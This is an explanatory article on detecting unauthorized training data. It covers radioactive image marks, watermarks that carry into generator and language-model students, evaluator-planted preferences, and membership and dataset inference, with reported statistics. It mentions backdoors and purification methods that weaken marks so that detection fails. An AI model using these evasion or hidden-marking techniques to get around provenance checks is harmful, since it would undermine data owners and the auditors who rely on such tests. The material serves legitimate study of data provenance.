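The new network's class scores are W φ_new(*x*), where W is the matrix of its class weights. These scores are approximately WM φ_old(*x*), so each row of WM is one class's weight vector expressed in the old representation. The test statistic is the cosine of the angle between that row and the class's direction **u**. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

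If the developer never used the marked pictures, **u** is a random direction that has nothing to do with the network. The cosine then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*d*. For a positive cosine τ, the p-value is:

P(cosine ≥ τ) = ½ [1 − I_{τ²}(½, (*d* − 1)/2)]

I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which here gives the probability that the cosine lies between −τ and τ. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of both tails, and multiplying by ½ keeps only the tail where **w** points towards **u**. In their preprint, Sablayrolles and colleagues printed I_{τ²}(½, (*d* − 1)/2) by itself as the p-value, which would make the strongest alignment look the least significant.

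As with the photographer's choice among 1,000 designs, the guarantee against false positives comes from the random draw, so it holds for any architecture. The researchers also ran the test on two public networks that had not trained on marked data and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, neither low enough to suggest training on marked data.

A ResNet-18 has *d* = 512, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√512, or about 0.044. Suppose the heron weights have a cosine of 0.044 with the heron mark. An unmarked network would reach that value about 16% of the time, so the result for herons alone means nothing. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with its own independent direction. Fisher's method combines the p-values of *k* classes into one number:

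Z = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_k)

Without marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2*k* and a variance of 4*k*. For 1,000 classes, Z should be about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 63. If every class has a p-value of 0.16, Z is about 3,670, and the combined p-value is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

With only ten classes, the same cosines would give a combined p-value of about 0.013. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) note in *Mendata* that the marks work less well on datasets with few classes, such as the ten-class CIFAR-10.

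### How much marked data the test needs

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so 1% is about 13 per class. The table shows the log₁₀ p-values reported in *Radioactive data* for different shares of marked data. A value of −5 means a p-value of 10⁻⁵. All the networks trained on random crops.

| Network tested | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, only the last layer trained | −38.0 | −138.2 | below −150 | below −150 |
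| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | −4.85 | −12.63 | −48.8 | below −150 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 |
| DenseNet-121, from scratch | −5.4 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 |
| VGG-16, from scratch | −2.1 | −4.5 | −13.0 | −33.3 |
| Student distilled from a marked ResNet-18 | −1.6 | −3.1 | −13.6 | −34.2 |

The test is most sensitive when the developer reuses the network that made the marks and trains only a new last layer, because the representation is then the same and doesn't have to be aligned. Training from scratch weakens the evidence, but marking 1% of the training data is still enough for the test to work on a ResNet-18. All the marks were made with a ResNet-18, and the test also detected them in networks with quite different designs. The evidence was weakest for VGG-16, with a p-value of about 0.007 when 1% of the data was marked.

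For comparison, Sablayrolles and colleagues ran a membership inference test on a ResNet-18. The test used 50,000 pictures that the network had not trained on but that came from the same source as its training data, an advantage a real tester would rarely have. It still gave much weaker evidence than the test for marks, with a log₁₀ p of −1.5 at 1% and −65.4 at 10%.

The marks lowered the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by at most about 0.7 percentage points. In a simpler experiment, the researchers added marks directly to the representations of half the data and compared the resulting class weights with those of a classifier trained on unmarked data. The cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.6, so the weights still mostly reflected what the pictures showed.

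The ImageNet results assume that the owner knows what else is in the training set, and few owners do. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers used a network trained on ImageNet to mark pictures from Places205, which has 205 categories of scene, and then trained a ResNet-18 on Places205 from scratch. With 10% of the pictures marked, log₁₀ p was −3.3, compared with less than −150 for ImageNet. With half of them marked, it was −11.6. Part of the difference from ImageNet may be due to Places205 having fewer classes to pool, and not only to the less suitable marking network.

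Random cropping made the marks easier to detect in networks trained from scratch. With 10% of the pictures marked, log₁₀ p was only −26.2 when the developer used central crops instead. The researchers suggest that different crops of a picture act as new pictures in training, but their representations all shift in the same direction, which makes the mark one of their more reliable features. When only the last layer was trained, central crops made the marks easier to detect than random crops did.

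Classes that were difficult for the network also had stronger marks. The formula for a training step suggests why. Once the network correctly classifies a picture of a heron with high confidence, 1 − *p* is close to zero and neither the heron nor the mark changes the weights much. In a difficult class, 1 − *p* stays large for longer, so the mark keeps accumulating.

### Testing without the weights

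Computing the cosine requires the model's weights, which companies often keep private. A tester who can only query the model can compare its loss on marked and unmarked pictures, but this comparison worked only when about 20% or more of the training data was marked. Below that share, the network did better on unmarked pictures even though it had trained on marked ones. The comparison also lacks a rigorous significance test. A mark can therefore be clear in the weights even when the share of marked data is far too small to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

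If the model reveals its full output probabilities, the tester can distil it into a student and examine the student's weights. The last row of the table shows that this works once about 2% of the data is marked. But because the mark passes from teacher to student, a positive result is harder to interpret. A company's model could carry the mark because the company distilled another developer's model, without ever having the marked pictures.

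An older way to mark a class is a backdoor, a pattern that, when present in an image, makes the network more confident in that class. When Sablayrolles and colleagues tried one on ImageNet, the pattern had to be strong enough to see. Any random noise of a similar kind had the same effect, so a positive result couldn't show that the network had trained on a particular owner's pictures.

### Weakening the marks

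All these experiments assume that the developer treats marked and unmarked pictures alike. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledged that a statistical analysis of the representations could reveal the marks. Three years later, Huang and colleagues showed that a developer can weaken the marks without finding out what they are. Their method starts from a small set of mostly unmarked pictures and slightly alters the rest so that their representations resemble those of the small set.

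The researchers marked 10% of CIFAR-100 and trained 20 models on it. Without purification, the test gave a p-value below 0.05 for all 20 models, and average accuracy was 71.0%. After purification, the test gave a p-value below 0.05 for between 2 and 10 models, depending on how they chose the small set, and accuracy was about 68 to 69%. One unmarked model in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance, so little of the evidence was left where purification worked best. Random noise that lowered accuracy about as much was less effective, leaving 7 to 14 models detectable.

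Purification was slightly less effective on fainter marks, but those marks were also harder to detect even without purification. A negative test is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use the data. Purifying the data isn't a sign of bad faith either, because it also protects a model against pictures that someone has altered to sabotage it.

### Image generators

An image generator can learn a mark that doesn't predict a label, because its loss depends on how well it models the pictures themselves. If it learns the mark, the mark may reappear in the pictures it generates, and a tester can look for it there without access to the weights. Much of the research concerns watermarks that one generator, the teacher, adds to its own pictures. A second generator, the student, trains on those pictures, and the researchers check whether its output has the watermark too. The detection rates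 below are the share of a student's pictures that the test flags at a false positive rate of 1%, so a detection rate of 1% is no better than chance.

Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, found that the standard watermarks don't survive when a latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, is trained on marked pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and generates a new one by starting from pure noise. A latent diffusion model does this on compressed pictures, and a separate network, the autoencoder, compresses them and turns the results back into pixels. The researchers tested three watermarks, Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and PRC, by training a student model on marked pictures from a teacher model. They detected the watermark in 100% of the teacher's pictures and 1% of the student's.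 Detection was still about 1% when the student trained on a single marked picture for 800 passes.

Meintz and colleagues give two reasons why watermarks can disappear. The first is that the autoencoder discards the fine detail that makes up some watermarks. They showed this for a fourth watermark, which they could no longer detect after compressing and restoring a picture. The three standard watermarks survive compression, so they must disappear later, during training. The researchers attribute this second loss to the way training repeatedly adds noise to the compressed picture and removes it.

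Diffusion models that work directly on pixels also kept some of these marks. When one was trained on pictures with the Tree-Ring watermark, the detection rate in its output was about 80%. The fourth watermark, which the autoencoder had erased, still had a detection rate of 82% after passing through two pixel models in a row. However, these models produce pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking the pictures to that size destroyed the Stable Signature and PRC watermarks before training began.

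### Watermarks for autoregressive image models

Some newer image generators are autoregressive, like language models. They build a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each depending on the ones before. Meintz and colleagues adapted a text watermark to these models and called the result WIAR. At each step, a pseudorandom function of the previous tokens splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the generator slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. A detector converts the finished picture back into tokens and counts the green ones.

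When student models were trained on marked pictures from a model of the same design, the mark's detection rate in their output was 29% to 38%, compared with 90% or more in the teachers' own pictures. Part of the difficulty is that converting a picture back into tokens changes some of them, about a third in one family of models. The mark did not pass between two different autoregressive designs, or from an autoregressive model to a latent diffusion model.

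Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, addressed this with a watermark for Infinity, an autoregressive model that predicts each token bit by bit. When they converted Infinity's pictures back into tokens, only 2.4% of the tokens matched the originals, but 77% of the bits did. BitMark therefore works on bits. In its standard form, it makes the pairs 01 and 10 more common by adding 2 to the model's score for whichever bit differs from the previous one. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, the favoured bit's probability rises to 88%. If its probability was only 1%, it rises to about 7%, so the watermark mostly changes bits that made little difference to the picture.

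In ordinary pictures, about half of all bit pairs are 01 or 10. In marked pictures, the share was 57.6%. The reported figures imply roughly 330,000 pairs per picture, enough to put this excess at about 88 standard deviations in a single picture. The principle is the same as pooling 1,000 faint cosines in a classifier, but here one picture supplies all the weak signals.

Kerner and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures marked with BitMark and fine-tuned other models on them. The detection rate was 99.7% for the output of another copy of Infinity and 98.9% for the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent diffusion model, the kind that had lost every earlier watermark. They think BitMark survives because it slightly changes every part of a picture, from its broad layout to its fine detail, so some of the mark remains whatever fine-tuning discards. They didn't test this explanation by removing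 the mark from one level at a time, but it fits their finding that BitMark usually survived an attack that adds noise to a compressed picture and then removes the noise.

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), a separate group, repeated the experiment with less marked data in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*. They fine-tuned Infinity on 1,000 pictures, of which only 10% had the watermark. Detection was 74%, and the median p-value for a single picture was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so a tester with many pictures would have strong evidence. When every training picture was marked, detection was 100% in Infinity and 98% in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also found that outsiders can make genuine photographs pass for marked ones, and that a threshold low enough to detect a student model trained on few marked pictures also accepts such forgeries.

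### Marks that carry through latent diffusion

By 2026, latent diffusion models also had a watermark that student models learn. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) mixes a fixed random pattern into the noise from which the model starts each picture. In the standard setting, the pattern supplies half the variance of that noise. The generated pictures keep their subject and style but differ slightly in shape or perspective. A small network learns to recognize marked pictures from their compressed versions, whereas the Tree-Ring detector reconstructs the starting noise.

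The team fine-tuned two other models on marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detection rate was 77% after full fine-tuning and 52% after fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA limits how far the weights can move more tightly, which may explain the lower rate, but the experiment didn't test this by varying the rank. For SANA, a model from a different family, the rate was 97% after full fine-tuning.

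Another approach puts the mark directly into the compressed pictures. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), a diffusion model was fine-tuned on pictures marked this way. From the pictures it then generated, a detector read an average of 94.8% of the watermark's bits correctly, compared with 95.2% for the program that added the original marks and 50% for guessing. Here the developer wants the model to learn the mark, so the result is weak evidence about detecting unauthorized use. It does show that adding and removing noise in the compressed space doesn't erase every mark.

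### When a network learns a mark

A network can learn a mark only if the mark is still in the data when the loss is computed. Cropping, shrinking, compression or conversion into tokens may remove it before then. This explains why the autoencoder stopped one watermark completely, and why BitMark gained so much from using bits, which survive conversion better than tokens.

Learning the mark must also lower the loss. In a classifier, the mark has to predict the label, which is why using the same watermark on every class fails and using a separate direction for each class succeeds. In a generator, the mark has to be part of what the model is trained to reproduce. The Getty Images watermark, which Stable Diffusion learned to draw, is an accidental example. *HMARK* (2025) argues for marks that alter the content of a picture, because diffusion models learn the structure of what pictures show and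 are likely to reproduce a shift in it.

Finally, the marked examples have to push the weights in a consistent direction. The radioactive mark for herons is the same in every heron picture, and BitMark favours the same pairs of bits everywhere. But PRC chooses the starting noise with a code designed to look random to anyone without the key. This helps hide the watermark but may leave a student model with no consistent pattern to learn.

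These conditions explain most of the results but don't guarantee that a mark will survive. Stable Signature hides the same message in every picture and survives compression, but latent diffusion models failed to learn it. Tree-Ring and SERUM both place a pattern in the starting noise, but only SERUM's has been detected in the output of a latent diffusion student. SERUM's pattern may be easier to learn, or its trained detector may pick up a kind of trace that Tree-Ring also leaves but Tree-Ring's detector misses. Nearly all the generator experiments fine-tuned a student only on marked pictures. Müller and colleagues reduced the marked share to 10%, still far more than one photographer could contribute to a dataset collected from the web.

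## Watermarked text and the models trained on it

An image watermark can hide in tiny changes to pixels, but readers would notice altered letters in a text. Text watermarks for language models therefore use the model's word choices. Developers designed them to identify machine-written text, but some also leave a trace in any model trained on that text.

### How word choice carries a mark

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number then determines which one it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words and the choice makes little difference to the reader. A watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding tokens, called the window. The word choices still look random to a reader,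 but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament. The key and the window determine a value of 0 or 1 for every candidate token. In one round, the generator draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with a 1, or either at random if they tie. The full method runs several rounds, each with its own set of values.

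Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and after the window "was cold and" the key gives "grey" the 1. "Overcast" wins a single round only if both draws are "overcast", which happens 25% of the time, so the probability of "grey" rises to 75%. For any choice between two words where the key favours one of them:

new probability of the favoured word = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is its original probability. The key gives only "grey" a 1 after about a quarter of all windows, and only "overcast" a 1 after about another quarter. After the other half, the two words tie and their probabilities don't change, so they remain equally common overall. Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if it preserves each token's probability on average.

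Unmarked text would contain about 50 favoured words in 100 such choices, with a standard deviation of 5. Marked text would contain about 75, which unmarked text would reach about three times in 10 million.

### Why a student learns the pattern

A student model doesn't have the teacher's key, but it can learn the key's effects if the key stays fixed, because a given window of preceding words then always favours the same next words. For example, if "was cold and" occurs often in the watermarked text and "grey" follows it three times as often as "overcast", the student lowers its loss by learning that ratio.

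The student can't learn a general rule, because the values for one window can't be predicted from those for another. It has to store each preference separately, which makes the trace more like memorization than generalization. Most windows are rare in the training data, so most of these preferences are slight. Suppose training raises the favoured word's probability from 50% to only 50.5%. Nobody could detect this in 100 choices, but in a million choices after different windows, the student would pick about 5,000 more favoured words than an unmarked model, a difference of ten standard deviations.

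Researchers first raised the idea that a model could learn a watermark as a way to add one deliberately. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* (2023) proposed training a student model to behave like a watermarked teacher, so that models with public weights would mark their own text. It also warned that an attacker could imitate a company's watermark to make harmful text look like the company's work.

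### The first test for unintended traces

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that a language model picks up a watermark even if nobody intends it to and only part of its training data is marked. The team used a green-list watermark with a window of two tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The team then fine-tuned a Llama 1 model of the same size on mixtures of marked and unmarked text.

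The watermark is hard to detect in the student's own output because most of the windows in that output never occurred in the marked training text. The researchers instead gave the student marked text as input and recorded the token it ranked most likely at each position. If the student has never been trained on text marked with this key, about a quarter of those predictions should be green.

Repetition can make the test unreliable, because the same window and prediction may recur many times and a model may copy a green token from the text it is reading. The team therefore counted each combination once and skipped windows that had already appeared in that text. For students that had never trained on marked data, the test on generated text gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ without the full set of rules and 0.42 with it, close to the expected 0.5.

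The kind of watermark also affects whether the test is valid. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines WaterMax, which generates several versions of a text and keeps the one that best matches the key. A model that has never seen the watermarked text but writes in a similar style would predict many of the same words, so the test would wrongly flag it. To avoid this, the key has to influence each token separately.

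The strength of the evidence depends on what the tester has access to, as the table shows.

| Access to the student | Tester has the marked training text | Tester has only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions at every position | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Only the text it writes | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

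The trace was stronger when the student fitted its data more closely. With all the data marked and 10,000 predictions scored, the p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. Full fine-tuning for three passes gave about 10⁻³², compared with 10⁻¹¹ for a form of LoRA.

The watermark was much easier to detect in the student's output when the window was short. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window and about 0.04 with a four-token window, although the watermark was almost equally detectable in the training text in both cases. Longer windows recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn each preference, and the tester is less likely to come across one that the student has learned.

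### Rewriting a dataset to mark it

Most authors and publishers own text that was not generated by a watermarked model. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, a method for marking such text. A language model rewords the text, using SynthID-Text and the owner's private key to choose the words, and the owner publishes only the reworded version.

The researchers reworded four question-and-answer datasets and fine-tuned three models on each with LoRA. To test a model, they asked it questions from the dataset and collected 100,000 tokens of answers. They scored only the 40,000 tokens where a separate model was least certain what would come next, because a watermark has the most influence there. The test needs neither the suspect model's weights nor its probabilities. The table shows the p-values.

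| Dataset | Llama 3.2, 3B | Phi-3, 3.8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med (medical questions) | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷² | 0.05 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 7.5 × 10⁻³² | 0.03 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 7.0 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Ten of the twelve results are very strong, and both borderline ones come from Phi-3. When the team ran the same tests on models that had not trained on the marked data, no p-value was below 0.10. However, six of those twelve p-values were 0.98 or higher, and a well-calibrated test would give a value that high only about once in 50 tries. The scores therefore seem to vary more than the formula assumes, possibly because common phrases recur in the answers. The same variation could make some p-values too low, so a result of 0.03 is weak evidence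 and the exact exponents are unreliable.

TRACE can also distinguish between owners. For a model fine-tuned on both Med and GSM8K, it gave p-values of about 10⁻¹²⁹ for Med and 10⁻⁴⁴ for GSM8K with the matching keys, and 1.0 for both with the keys swapped.

The reworded answers were close in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.85 to 0.91 out of a maximum of 1 on a similarity measure. Most models trained on them performed about as well as models trained on the originals, although Phi-3's answers on Med overlapped much less with the reference answers. Rewording may be acceptable for a collection of medical questions, but a novelist is unlikely to publish a machine's paraphrase of a novel to protect it.

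### Marked reasoning and the amount of data

Developers often distil a reasoning model by training a smaller one on its written solutions. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three watermarks, including SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max, survive distillation. Gumbel-max uses the key and the window to give each token a number *R* between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest value of *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. If two words are equally likely, it always picks the one with the larger *R*, so "grey" would follow "was cold and" every time instead of 75% of the time.

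Gumbel-max is distortion-free across windows, but it gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a prompt and can trap the model in a loop. TextSeal, the team's own watermark, reduces this repetition by switching at random between two keys. In this experiment it used the second key 10% of the time.

For each watermark, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers removed unfinished, repetitive and wrong solutions, then used LoRA to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest. To test the Qwen model, they ran it on its own training solutions and checked its predictions against the watermark key.

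| Watermark | Solutions kept | p-value for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

TextSeal gave the strongest result, but its student had also trained on more text than the Gumbel-max student. Gumbel-max solutions fell into loops more often, so fewer passed the filter, and those that did were shorter. The team therefore repeated the experiment twice, first with 1,991 solutions for each watermark and then with about 15.1 million characters for each. All three watermarks remained clearly detectable, but Gumbel-max now gave the strongest signal. So TextSeal's lead depended on the unequal amounts of data, but the transfer itself doesn't.

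The size of that lead is also uncertain. The TextSeal test gave more weight to uncertain tokens, and the paper reports a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for the same weighting in another comparison.

The watermarks didn't stop the students from learning mathematics. Their accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked solutions. A company that records its model's output would have the marked text for this test, but it would also need access to the predictions of a rival's model at every position.

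### A mark that passes through scores

A student can also learn from a stronger model without training on any of its text. The student writes several answers to a problem, the stronger model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) showed that the scores alone can carry a mark.

The mark is a set of preferences between equally acceptable ways of answering, such as ending a solution with "Therefore" or "So", or solving a geometry problem with or without coordinates. The evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 100. If the answer scores at least 60, the evaluator adds 5 points for the preferred way and subtracts 5 for the alternative, so two equally good answers can differ by 10 points. The student writes 16 answers to each problem, and training compares their scores, so even a small difference repeatedly moves the student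 toward the preferred way.

With one preference at a time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used the preferred way 17.7 to 64.9 percentage points more often than a model trained on ordinary scores, depending on the test. A small Qwen model shifted by 6.0 to 11.8 points. With four preferences at once, the average shift was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine combinations of student and evaluator. The mark usually had little effect on how many problems the students solved.

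Li and colleagues tested for the mark by comparing each suspect model's answers with those of 100 unmarked models from the same family, all trained in the same way. Eight marked students, four in each of two settings, scored higher than every model in their comparison group, which gives each a p-value of 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 comparisons. Forty unmarked models from other families scored below the thresholds. Auditors need only answers from the suspect model, but few outside auditors could train the 100 comparison models.

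The mark also remained after further training. After 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama model's shifts on two mathematics tests fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points and from 64.9 to 58.4. For a larger Qwen model whose mark consisted of problem-solving strategies, the shift stayed at about 15 points. It rose to 18.7 points after further training on unmarked scores from a different evaluator.

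Deliberate removal worked better. Fine-tuning on problems that gave equal exposure to all the marked features reduced the shift to 7.2 points after 2,048 steps. Rewarding the opposite preferences reduced it to 1.8 points, but this method requires knowing which preferences the evaluator had favoured.

### What weakens the trace

A smaller share of marked data gives the student fewer chances to learn each preference. The lowest share in the 2024 experiments was 1% of a fine-tuning set, or about 140,000 tokens. A text owner's share of a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens would usually be far smaller, and none of these experiments tested a share that small.

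The watermark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. In the one-round tournament, a favoured word with probability *p* gains *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25 percentage points when *p* is 50%, 9 when it is 90%, and about 1 when it is 99%. Factual statements and computer code often allow just one correct token. TRACE was also weaker on datasets whose answers were single letters. When the researchers instead had the models continue passages from these datasets and scored 10,000 tokens, the p-values were still about 10⁻⁷.

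Paraphrasing changes both the windows and the choices. With a window of three tokens, replacing one token also changes the windows for the next three, so replacing every fourth token could break the link between the key and every choice. Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Sander and colleagues suggested paraphrasing as a way to remove the trace from training data but didn't test it.

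Further training on unmarked text weakens the trace without necessarily erasing it. In the 2024 study, a second round of fine-tuning on text written by people raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The TRACE team continued training the Llama model fine-tuned on marked Alpaca data, using 2.94 million unmarked examples, and the p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶. Both students had first trained on a high concentration of marked text, so a trace from a few scattered pages might fade sooner.

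### Claude's watermark

Text watermarking is now widely used. Google's Gemini already used SynthID-Text, and Anthropic says its new Claude models carry a version of it. Anthropic's policy covers models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that it applies wherever Anthropic offers Claude. The company is also adding the watermark to older models. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), users can't turn it off.

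Anthropic says that it introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. It doesn't say that it plans to use the watermark to detect models trained on Claude's text. The experiments with SynthID-Text suggest that such a test could work, but how well would depend partly on the length of the window and how long Anthropic keeps the same key. If the key changed often, the same window would favour different words at different times, and the preferences would partly cancel out in a model trained on the text.

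A positive result would show that marked text had reached the student's training data, but not that its developer had deliberately distilled Claude. The developer might have collected web pages that people wrote with Claude's help. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, so a model could pick up the mark from a company's translated press releases.

Outsiders would also find such an accusation hard to check, since the test requires the key. Anthropic plans to offer a service for detecting the watermark in text, but *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that the company alone will control it. Outsiders also couldn't use a service that scores passages to run the more sensitive tests, which check a student's prediction at each position against the key.

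## Detecting the use of data that carries no mark

Most of the books, articles and photographs in existing training sets carried no watermark or canary, so their owners can look only for an effect of training itself. A model usually predicts the examples it trained on slightly better than it would have if it hadn't trained on them. The hard part is finding out how well it would have predicted them otherwise.

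### Membership inference

A test that flags every example with a loss below a fixed cutoff will wrongly flag some text that is easy to predict but was not in the training data. A model will have a low loss on a list of the months whether or not it trained on that particular list. Many tests therefore adjust for difficulty. They may compare the loss with the size of the text after compression, with another model's loss, or with the loss on a copy of the text that has synonyms swapped in or typing errors added. A test called Min-K% Prob averages the loss over only the least probable tokens in a passage.

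A stronger approach measures the difficulty of each example directly. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models train on a given passage and half do not. This gives two distributions of the loss on that passage, and the test compares how well each explains the loss of the model under investigation:

likelihood ratio = P(observed loss | trained on the passage) ÷ P(observed loss | not trained on it)

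Suppose the loss on a passage averages 2.8 in reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 2.75, that loss is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the passage as if it did not. For an easier passage with averages of 2.70 and 2.76 and the same standard deviation, this likelihood ratio is about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. The best-known test of this kind is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the 2021 paper where they argued for judging tests at low false positive rates.

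Each reference model takes about as much computation to train as the suspect model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out how well LiRA works on language models. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random example that the model did not train on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

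When the models made one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe, the AUC was always below 0.7. It did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2% in the case tested, so a shortage of reference models doesn't explain the weak results. Repeating data made a bigger difference. A 44-million-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.744 after two passes through half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass through all of it.

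LiRA thus detects a signal that weaker tests often miss, but the signal is too weak to settle whether a model trained on one ordinary passage. Commercial models typically train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the capacity-based scaling law predicts that at 100 or more tokens per parameter, a test using only the loss does no better than guessing for average text. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified an example and how easily they could extract it from the model.

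Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if few of the tested items were in the training set. For example, a test might flag 1% of training examples and 0.1% of other examples. Among 10,000 items, half of them training examples, it would flag about 50 correctly and 5 wrongly. If only 100 were training examples, it would flag about 1 correctly and 10 wrongly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, for models that generalize well, LiRA's precision (the share of flagged items that are training examples) fell substantially when few of the tested items were training examples. The scores still ranked examples usefully, so LiRA is better suited to comparing risks than to identifying particular training examples.

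Lookalikes are a further problem because they can raise the false positive rate. In one of Rezaei and Liu's experiments with small photographs, LiRA had a false positive rate of 0.034% on the auditor's own test data and a rate about 32 times higher on lookalikes from another public collection. A defendant could find such pictures without knowing which test the auditor had used. Rezaei and Liu compare this to DNA evidence, where the probability of a chance match depends on the population a suspect comes from.

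### Dataset inference

An author usually wants to know whether a company used a whole book or archive, so a test can pool weak evidence from many passages. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced dataset inference in 2021 to show that a suspect classifier was derived from an owner's private training data. Their method uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training examples, so new examples lie closer to it on average. The method estimates a picture's distance from the boundary by altering the picture in random steps until the classifier's answer changes. Because one distance is weak evidence, the owner compares the average for the disputed pictures with the average for similar pictures that nobody trained on.

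Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the idea to language models. The author supplies two sets of text: a suspect set of published work and a held-out set, such as unpublished drafts, that no developer could have obtained. The test then has three steps:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for every passage in both sets, including the model's loss, Min-K% Prob and the effect of typing errors.
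2. On one part of each set, fit a linear regression that predicts from the scores whether a passage is suspect or held out. The regression learns which scores are useful for this kind of text.
3. Apply the regression to the remaining passages and use a t-test to check whether its average output differs between the two sets.

The t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. If the averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation and each set has 1,000 passages, the result is 0.1 ÷ √(2/1,000), or about 2.2, giving a p-value of about 0.013. Fitting and testing on different passages keeps the regression from producing a difference merely by memorizing which passages belong to which set.

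The team tested the method on Pythia models, whose public training data, the Pile, includes a held-out portion. With 1,000 passages from each of 20 subsets, the p-value was always below 0.1, and often around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. When both sets came from the held-out portion, the p-value was always above 0.1.

Part of that second result comes from the way they combined ten p-values from different random splits:

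combined p-value = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

The combined value is never lower than the largest of the ten p-values, and ten p-values of 0.05 give 0.40. This makes the test strict, provided the two sets differ only in whether the model could have trained on them.

### Classifiers that never query the model

Researchers often evaluate membership tests by comparing text from a model's training data with text from after its cutoff date. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested whether such texts can be told apart without the model. They built "blind" classifiers, which use only the text or captions, for eight evaluation datasets. Some classifiers looked for dates, some counted words, and some searched for short phrases common in the training examples and rare elsewhere.

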